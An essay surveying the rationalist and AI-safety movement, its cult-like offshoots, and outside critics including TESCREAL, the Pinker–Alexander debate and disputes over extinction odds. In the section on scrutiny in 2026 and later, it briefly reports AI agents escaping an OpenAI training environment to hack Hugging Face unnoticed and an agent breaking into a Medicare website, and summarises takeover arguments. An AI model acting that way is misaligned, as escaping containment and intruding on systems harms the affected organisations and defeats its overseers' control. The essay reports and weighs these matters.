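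Some of the causes are habits that rationalists admire. They try to take ideas seriously, which means acting on whatever follows from a belief, and they praise people who break conventions to get something done. Jessica Taylor told Brennan that members who distrust ordinary experts often still hand their thinking over to others, "but not to the typical authorities". Brennan doesn't want rationalists to give up these habits, which helped them recognise the danger of Covid-19 early. But Brennan recommends trusting a chain of reasoning less the longer it gets. If each of ten steps has a 90% chance of being right, the chance that they all are is only about 35%. Brennan also wants members to treat some acts, such as murder, as forbidden even when the argument for them looks excellent.

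### How unusual these groups are

Max Read, a journalist who wrote a newsletter about the Zizians, calls rationalism a breeding ground for cult-like groups. One of Brennan's interviewees suspected that rationalists are no more dysfunctional than other people and that their failures just make better stories. Nobody has counted comparable groups in other communities, such as yoga teachers or evangelical students, so neither claim is easy to test.

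The rationalists and effective altruists together number perhaps 10,000. At roughly the average American murder rate of six per 100,000 people a year, a group that size would commit about six murders in a decade. Prosecutors attribute four to the Zizians. This very rough comparison makes the movement look less violent than it should, because well-educated programmers commit far fewer murders than average and many members live in countries with less violence. It also shows little about the movement as a whole, since a single group of about ten people accounts for all four.

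Strange groups might also be more common among rationalists even if rationalist ideas don't cause them. A community that welcomes people who distrust authority and enjoy hidden knowledge will attract some who enjoy it whether or not it is true. *The Cult Deficit*, an EA Forum post, discusses the idea that cults have become rarer in the United States because fewer people take unorthodox ideas seriously. If this speculative idea is right, a movement that values taking such ideas seriously might have more than its share of cults.

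Studying only the groups that ended badly can't show which habits are dangerous. Suppose 40 of 100 rationalist group houses held long sessions about their members' psychology, and six of the 100 went badly wrong, including five of those 40. A reporter who visited only those six would find such sessions in nearly every one. The sessions would be a warning sign, because one in eight houses that held them went wrong, compared with one in 60 of the others, but 35 of the 40 would have been fine. Brennan talked to people from a few groups that turned out well, which helps, but there is no list of all the other groups.

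The witnesses' accounts may be unreliable. Curzi and Taylor described events from years earlier, and Taylor had been psychotic during some of them. People who leave a group in anger may remember it as worse than it was, while those who stayed have friends and reputations to protect. The best-supported claims are the ones both groups agree on, such as that Leverage was secretive and that its teams differed widely.

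## What outside critics say, and the replies

For most of its history the movement had few outside critics because few outsiders had heard of it. By autumn 2026, senators were discussing its central idea, and journalists who normally covered elections were trying to decide whether to believe its proponents.

### Why scrutiny rose in autumn 2026

In July, a swarm of AI agents got out of an OpenAI training environment, coordinated with each other, and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools. OpenAI found out only when Hugging Face told it, according to the journalist Jesse Singal's *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony*. In September, a 27-year-old researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, were "gambling with our lives", and that people building AI earnestly believed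 it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher who was staying at Anthropic, agreed with him and put the chance at more than 10% within ten years.

Philip Ball, in Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, found it odd that this caused such a stir, because Yudkowsky and Soares had published a book of similar warnings the year before, and Bostrom had given them in 2014. But Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the pollster David Shor, who found that AI had gained as much importance for voters in one week as in the previous year. Shor reported that 64% of voters thought it at least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival, although AI still ranked only 22nd of 39 issues, about level with crime.

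Politicians reacted too. Soares had arranged to meet one member of Congress, but about six came through the room and asked how much time was left. At a Senate hearing on rogue AI where Daniel Kokotajlo testified, one senator asked whether it should be illegal for AI to improve itself. Mowshowitz also says that Representative Greg Casar, one of the two sponsors of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, became worried directly because of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. If so, the book influenced this bill more than the documents behind Sanders's earlier bill suggest.

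The attention brought hostility. In October Mowshowitz complained that opponents were mainly attacking the people associated with AI safety, especially effective altruists, instead of answering their arguments. He is associated with AI safety himself, so he is hardly neutral, and asking where somebody got their ideas isn't always a smear.

A writer at Talking Points Memo, an American politics website, admitted to having no expertise in AI but had noticed how many of the people predicting extinction were rationalists, effective altruists or longtermists. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Coxon himself had spent formative years among London's rationalists. According to a later post on Talking Points Memo, the same communities supplied many of the people building AI as well as many of those warning about it. The writer called their ideas, at least in the popular versions, "absurd and nonsensical",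 and found it worrying that so many of the warnings came from these communities, but cautioned readers not to conclude that AI must therefore be fine.

That is the right way to treat such evidence. A belief's odd origin doesn't make it false, but it does matter to anyone relying on the believers' word. Suppose you give AI a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and you think an insider is three times as likely to give a warning if the danger is real as if it isn't. One warning should raise your 10% to 25%, and a second, independent warning should raise it to 50%. If both insiders learned to worry from the same blogs, the second warning adds very little. What Coxon saw at the two companies is evidence in its own right, but his opinion about extinction may partly repeat Yudkowsky's.

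### A religion in technical dress

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, made the best-known comparison between AI futurism and religion in his 2010 book *Apocalyptic AI*. Ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses promised people who felt trapped in a corrupt world that God would soon replace it with a perfect one and give them new bodies. Geraci found much the same story in popular books by Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec, who expected machines to transform the world and human minds to move into them. He also thought the story helped researchers win prestige and money.

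In August 2025 *The New York Times* published a report on Lighthaven by Cade Metz, whose earlier article had led Scott Alexander to take down his blog. The report presented the rationalist movement as a kind of religion for Silicon Valley. Like a religion, the movement has founding texts, a winter festival and a place to gather, and many rationalists think that a vastly superior being may soon end the world. An essay in *The Point* goes further, calling the technology industry's wider ideology an "apocalypse cult" and saying that its clever believers have volunteered to be its priests.

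The usual reply is that the resemblance doesn't show the beliefs are false. An engineer who warns that a dam is about to burst sounds a little like Noah, but people who live below the dam should still ask her what is wrong with it. The comparison may explain why the idea of superintelligence appeals to some people and why they would find it hard to give up, but it isn't evidence about whether machines will be able to design better machines.

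Geraci's comparison is also inexact. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) points out that Christian millenarians expected Christ to turn the world into a permanent utopia, whereas people who fear technology expect it to destroy the world. The comparison therefore fits Kurzweil better than Yudkowsky.

Palladium compares the fear that AI will end civilisation to earlier false alarms about nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation and global warming. It finds no such predictions in the early Industrial Revolution and only one partial example in the later nineteenth century, when intellectuals worried that coal would run out. It concludes that the demand for such apocalypses greatly exceeds the supply, but accepts that people should judge the reasoning behind each prediction separately.

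A record of false alarms is some evidence against the next one, but it is hard to say how much. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace suggested a rule that gives something that has failed to happen *n* times in a row a 1 in *n* + 2 chance of happening next time. After four failed predictions of apocalypse, the fifth would have a one in six chance of being right. After a hundred, the next would have about a 1% chance. The estimate therefore depends almost entirely on which predictions one counts, and it is too early to count predictions of nuclear war as failures. The record also can't include a correct prediction of human extinction, because nobody would be left to look back on it.

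Some religious groups have simply chosen a new date when a prophecy failed. Rationalists have moved their dates too, and Yudkowsky has moved his more than once. But prophets rarely check their predictions in public, whereas *AI 2027* graded its own and reported that progress had been slower than it predicted.

### TESCREAL

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies the harm AI does, and Émile Torres, a philosopher who used to be a longtermist, think the movement's most important ancestor is eugenics, the attempt to improve the human species by controlling who has children. Their acronym TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. (Cosmists hope that humanity's descendants will spread through space, and longtermists think that our effect on the distant future is among the most important considerations in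 ethics.)

In a 2024 paper, Gebru and Torres argued that these seven belong together because they continue the eugenicists' project. Early twentieth-century eugenicists ranked people by their supposed intelligence and wanted to breed better ones. Transhumanists also want to create superior beings, but through genetic engineering and computers. Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism", was also president of the British Eugenics Society. Gebru and Torres see the race to build AGI as the latest stage of this project, and argue that the promise of utopia gives companies an excuse to neglect the people AI harms now.

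The essay in The Point also discusses the statistician Karl Pearson, who developed his methods largely to support his belief that nations should breed from their "better stocks". It describes the same habit of mind in a dissertation by Nick Beckstead, later an executive at FTX's charity, who argued that saving lives in rich countries could do more good because people there are more productive and innovative. The essay concedes that many effective altruists rejected this argument.

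The history is real, but it can't settle whether an intelligence explosion will happen. Pearson's politics don't invalidate the results when doctors use his methods to test drugs or researchers use them to detect racial bias in software. Likewise, a prediction that AI will surpass humans by 2040 is true or false whoever makes it. An idea's ancestry matters more when the question is what people ought to want. A plan for what a superintelligence should do depends on its designers' values, and outsiders who know about the community's disputes over race and IQ have good reason to ask whose interests the plan would serve.

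Gebru and Torres also have a case against general-purpose systems that is separate from their argument about ancestry, and Yudkowsky would agree with most of it. They argue that nobody can properly test a system meant to do anything at all, because it has no specification like the load a bridge has to carry. They would prefer companies to build tools for particular jobs.

Ozy Brennan's *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, in the magazine *Asterisk*, replies mainly to Torres. Brennan thinks the label is useful up to a point. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks anyone who delays it is responsible for deaths. Yet both assume that the future will soon get very strange and that AI will largely determine it. Similarly, American Republicans and Democrats might look alike to a medieval peasant, who would find it strange that both think citizens should choose their rulers.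 But Brennan thinks Torres treats everyone who holds one of the seven beliefs as if they held all of them, when many effective altruists worry about AI without wanting to become posthuman.

Torres also argues that longtermism could justify almost anything, because no harm to living people is large compared with the loss of trillions of future ones. Brennan answers that philosophers in every school discuss repugnant thought experiments and that very few act on them. Brennan says people devote their careers to AI safety because they think AI could well kill everyone within a few decades, not because of a one-in-a-billion chance of saving the galaxy. That danger would be reason enough even without counting future people. Brennan concludes that the underlying disagreement between Torres and the longtermists is about facts. Brennan also argues that longtermism doesn't always favour focusing on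 AI, citing Toby Ord's estimate that climate change has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing extinction. In Brennan's view, someone who cared only about the living might want to do a bit more to reduce that risk, but a consistent longtermist should seriously consider banning aeroplanes for a while.

Brennan is right about the label, but the last example suggests that the dispute isn't only about facts. Two people can agree on Ord's figure and still disagree about the aeroplanes, because only one of them counts people who don't exist yet. Torres, a fierce critic of the movement, also takes the danger seriously. They agree with Yudkowsky about halting the technology and support a moratorium on AI research. In *Every Day Feels Like a Funeral* (Torres, 2026), they write that the global predicament has been getting worse for years.

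### Whose safety?

In *Whose Safety?* (2026), Mírian Silva and Serena Oduro try to test part of the argument about eugenics on published research. They start from Sylvia Wynter's argument that modern Western thought takes one kind of person, the prosperous white man, to stand for all of humanity. If AI safety researchers do this, we would expect them to treat harm to Black people as "bias", a lesser problem for somebody else to handle. Silva and Oduro stated in advance which results would prove them wrong, then had language models classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025.

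Safety grew from 0.5% of the papers to 6.4% and overtook ethics. Only 11% of the safety papers mentioned direct harms to society, compared with 78% of the ethics papers. Of 2,182 safety papers, eight mentioned race and none named Black communities. Another 254 papers across the conferences were mainly about race, and 55% of those came from three small ethics conferences. They made up about one in 12 papers at the ethics conferences and one in 590 elsewhere.

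This result is partly due to the method. The models had to give each paper a single label, and the definition of ethics included discrimination while the definition of safety didn't. A paper about racist language models would therefore usually count as ethics, however dangerous its authors thought the problem was.

But AI companies draw that boundary themselves. Silva and Oduro point out that the companies' own safety rules mostly cover weapons, hacking and loss of control, and have no threshold at which discrimination would force a company to act. Nvidia and Cohere are exceptions. One widely used health algorithm referred too few Black patients for extra care, and mistakes like that can shorten lives. The usual defence is that extinction would be worse, as Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute said when an interviewer asked him about surveillance. Extinction would be worse, but companies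 still have to deal with lesser harms. The study is fair criticism of how the field chooses its problems, but it doesn't settle whether superintelligence is a real problem.

### Money, power and distraction

The science writer Adam Becker explains the movement's success differently. In *More Everything Forever* (2025), he argues that Silicon Valley's hopes for space colonies, immortality and superintelligence depend on bad science and suit the billionaires who fund them. On his account, a billionaire who believes he is rescuing trillions of future people has a strong reason to keep his money and power and to ignore complaints about how he runs his business.

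Critics of the AI companies often add that the warnings are good advertising. Ball thinks the industry has set the terms of the debate by encouraging a myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand. He quotes the linguist Emily Bender, who complains that reporters treat people in the industry as the experts and put its critics in a "sceptics box". Defector's *What If We Could Have A Future?* argues that insiders who talk about extinction want to shift the question from whether to build AI to how, and notes that nearly all of them still work at the companies.

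Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, distinguishes three versions of the charge that AI companies promote fear of AI for their own benefit: that they are exaggerating their products' power, distracting people from the harm they do now, or seeking regulations that only large companies could afford to follow. He rejects all three, for much the same reasons. Of 1,580 AI researchers surveyed in 2024, most of them academics, over half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly permanent. Geoffrey Hinton left Google and now warns people about the technology he helped to invent. Daniel Kokotajlo risked about $2 million in shares by refusing to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, was debating the danger with Yudkowsky in 2013, before he worked in the industry and before Anthropic or OpenAI existed,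 so he had nothing to sell.

Mowshowitz adds that the companies discourage their employees from discussing extinction in public, and that some of the most worried have had to resign to speak. This is hard to reconcile with a plot. MIRI, which has done more than anyone to spread the idea, also wants governments to shut the industry down.

All this is good evidence that the fear is sincere, but not that it is justified, since people have given up more than shares for false beliefs. It also doesn't answer the milder charge that a sincere belief can be very convenient. Amodei's history fits that charge as well as it fits Alexander's defence. He worried about a race between AI companies, hired an adviser at OpenAI to help prevent one, and then founded a company that is now in the race. Steven Pinker has remarked that many people in the industry have a similar story. Carissa Véliz, an Oxford philosopher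 whom The Irish Times interviewed for *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026), suspects that for some of them the warnings are partly marketing. Her better point, which applies equally if the warnings are sincere, is that executives are gambling mostly with other people's lives, as bankers gambled with other people's money before 2008.

One open letter shows how hard it is to infer motives from behaviour. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reports that 1,224 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to help develop ways to slow automated AI research worldwide. The letter contradicts Defector's claim that insiders want AI to seem inevitable. But the employees asked only for the means to slow down later, and OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. A cynic could say that the companies gave up nothing by endorsing it. The companies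 could truthfully reply that none of them can safely stop alone.

Critics can call talk of AI doom a distraction without alleging bad motives. In *The problem with P(doom)*, the economist Tim Harford (2026) worries that talk of AI has made people forget about nuclear war, pandemics and financial crises. After an OpenAI agent broke into a Medicare website, Zack Korman (2026) argued in *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity* that the real danger from AI is mundane and that AI companies' fixation on a coming "machine god" is making it worse.

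Attention is limited, so this could be true, but the growth of one worry doesn't show that it shrank another. Silva and Oduro found that safety papers had become more common than ethics papers, which could happen even if nobody abandoned ethics for safety. The Medicare and Hugging Face incidents are also poor examples for separating the two kinds of danger. An agent that breaks out of its test environment is an ordinary security failure and also what Yudkowsky has been warning about for twenty years, so better containment would help with both.

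### Pinker and Alexander on intelligence

David Thorstad doubts that machine intelligence would grow fast enough for an explosion. Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, has long made the more basic objection that people who fear superintelligence misunderstand what intelligence is.

He and Alexander had already argued about this in 2022. Scott Aaronson recalls in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* that Pinker and his allies were more impressed by GPT-3's blunders, while Aaronson and Alexander were more impressed by its abilities. In remarks quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), Pinker complained that people worried about AI start with a couple of assumptions and add "one dubious assumption after another".

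On 20 September 2026, Alexander challenged Pinker on X to a public debate and accused him of promoting people who dismissed the fear of AI because those who hold it are male or live unconventionally. Pinker (2026), in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, denied making personal attacks, praised Alexander's integrity and declined, because he thought public debates reward clever insults and are no way to find the truth. He stood by his view that most stories of AI doom are preposterous, and set out four arguments.

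Pinker's first objection is that stories of an intelligence explosion treat intelligence as a single quantity that rises from animals through dull and clever humans to a machine that knows everything. He thinks an intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and that however well it reasons, it can learn about the world only by observing it and doing experiments.

Alexander replied that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, however the word is defined, and that a later model will be more intelligent than people. In 2022, critics had noticed that GPT-3 couldn't correctly answer how many trophies are on a table if you put down two and add another. Alexander predicted that larger models would stop making such mistakes, and Pinker doubted it. An OpenAI model has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

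Statistics also support Alexander. The same models tend to be best at nearly everything, so a model that is good at translation is more likely than others to be good at programming. One study he cites found that a single factor explains about 80% of the differences between models' scores on a typical test, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.9 between the factor and the scores. Researchers have found a weaker version of this pattern in people and rats.

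He compares Pinker's argument to a joke paper from 2017, which "proved" that machines can never be larger than humans. A cruise ship is bigger than a person, but by the paper's reasoning it makes no sense to call anything bigger than a person, because some people are tall and thin while others are short and fat, so size isn't one quantity.

This answers half of Pinker's argument very well. "More intelligent" can be a useful description without being perfectly precise, and AI could be dangerous long before it knew everything. But it doesn't answer the other half. A general factor shows that abilities have risen together so far, mostly on tests that require no physical work. It doesn't show how much an AI could find out without doing slow experiments in the real world, and the argument about a software-only explosion depends on a closely related question.

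Pinker has also argued that stories about AI taking over project an "alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. In his view, men who seek power evolved to compete for it, but a machine can solve problems without seeking power. The reply is that the danger doesn't depend on a love of power. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI would take over because it has some other goal and people are in the way. The hack of Hugging Face by AI agents fell far short of a takeover, but it shows that AI can cause trouble nobody asked for without an evolved drive for power.

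ITHome (IT之家), a Chinese technology site, reports that Pinker admitted to underestimating both how capable language models would become and how recklessly companies would release them. He takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and uncontrolled agents seriously, and wants careful engineering, independent oversight and legal liability. He thinks predictions of doom don't help with any of these. Alexander wants more safety research and an international agreement to slow AI down.

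Pinker answered again on 23 November with *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026). It opens with the passage of *AI 2027* in which an AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. Pinker remarks that 2027, which the scenario's authors had called the most likely year, was then about six weeks away. This is a little unfair, because 2027 was their date for the intelligence explosion, and the killing comes in 2030.

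Hollis Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, judged the exchange in Rand's voice and found that the two men disagreed less than its length suggested. Both think AI is dangerous and want to regulate it but not ban it. They disagree mainly about what sort of thing it is. Robbins sided with Pinker on intelligence, arguing that Alexander never said what the machine would be smarter *at*.

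Other critics accept that AI will become very powerful but think it is more likely to help. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* suggests replacing "destroy humanity" with "save humanity" in the usual scenarios and seeing how much more plausible they sound. For example, AI might help somebody design a deadly virus, but it could also help design a vaccine against every virus. This is a good reason not to ban useful tools lightly, but it doesn't do much to answer Yudkowsky, who doubts that anybody would control the AI that was supposed to make the vaccine. A virus can also spread faster than people can manufacture and distribute doses.

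### Putting odds on extinction

Alexander has put the probability that AI will kill everyone at one in five and, on another occasion, one in three. Pinker calls such numbers "moods with decimal points". Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* compares them to a late-night dormitory conversation and suggests that Silicon Valley encourages this kind of estimate. An investor who hears ten wild business plans can sensibly fund them all, because one success will pay for nine failures. People who spend their days among such plans may get used to attaching odds to things that nobody knows how to estimate.

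Published estimates differ widely. Véliz cites nine forecasters who gave a 30.5% chance that AI would kill most of humanity by 2200, and a study of 89 top forecasters and other experts that put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 0.38%. The questions were different, so the gap is less absurd than it looks, but she has a point that we can learn little about the world from numbers this far apart. Even Hinton, who called 10% "not unreasonable", added that nobody knows how to make a sensible estimate.

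People who refuse to estimate the probability of a disaster still have to decide what to do about it. A government that spends nothing on prevention is acting as if the probability were close to zero, and not knowing the probability is no better reason to assume zero than to assume 30%.

Harford describes a project that might help. The forecaster Philip Tetlock is helping to run a system in which AI models predict disasters of several sizes, starting with those that cost a billion pounds or kill a thousand people. The models estimate the chance that AI will kill about a billion people at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. Nobody will be able to check a forecast of extinction and learn from it, but people can check forecasts of smaller disasters. If the models underestimate the risk of those, people will know not to trust their forecasts of large ones.

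### Sympathetic outsiders

The British science journalist Tom Chivers wrote the fullest friendly account of the movement, *The AI Does Not Hate You* (2019). Paul Crowley, a rationalist, had told him that he didn't expect Chivers's children to die of old age, because he thought AI would either kill them or cure ageing. Chivers wanted to find out why a kind and sensible man would say this. He came to like the rationalists, thought it unfair to call them a cult, and took the danger seriously without sharing Crowley's confidence. He was writing before the first public accounts of Leverage Research and before the Zizians became known, so he might put some of it differently now.

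Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who spent years arguing that language models were overrated, thought Coxon exaggerated what AI would do soon, but still found the account of how people at the two companies think plausible and disturbing. Talking Points Memo quoted him partly to warn readers on the left, many of whom had assumed that anything AI companies' staff say must be a trick.

A *Financial Times* column, which appeared in Spanish as El Cronista's *¿El fin de la humanidad por culpa de la IA?*, advised readers to suspect their own reactions as well. AI is new, hard to understand and possibly fatal, and these features make a risk feel worse than it is. But people also tend to underrate dangers they have never experienced, such as extinction. The column acknowledged that readers might distrust longtermists, who may have mocked them for giving money to a donkey sanctuary instead of helping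 to buy experts a luxurious conference centre, but it said this doesn't make longtermists wrong about AI.
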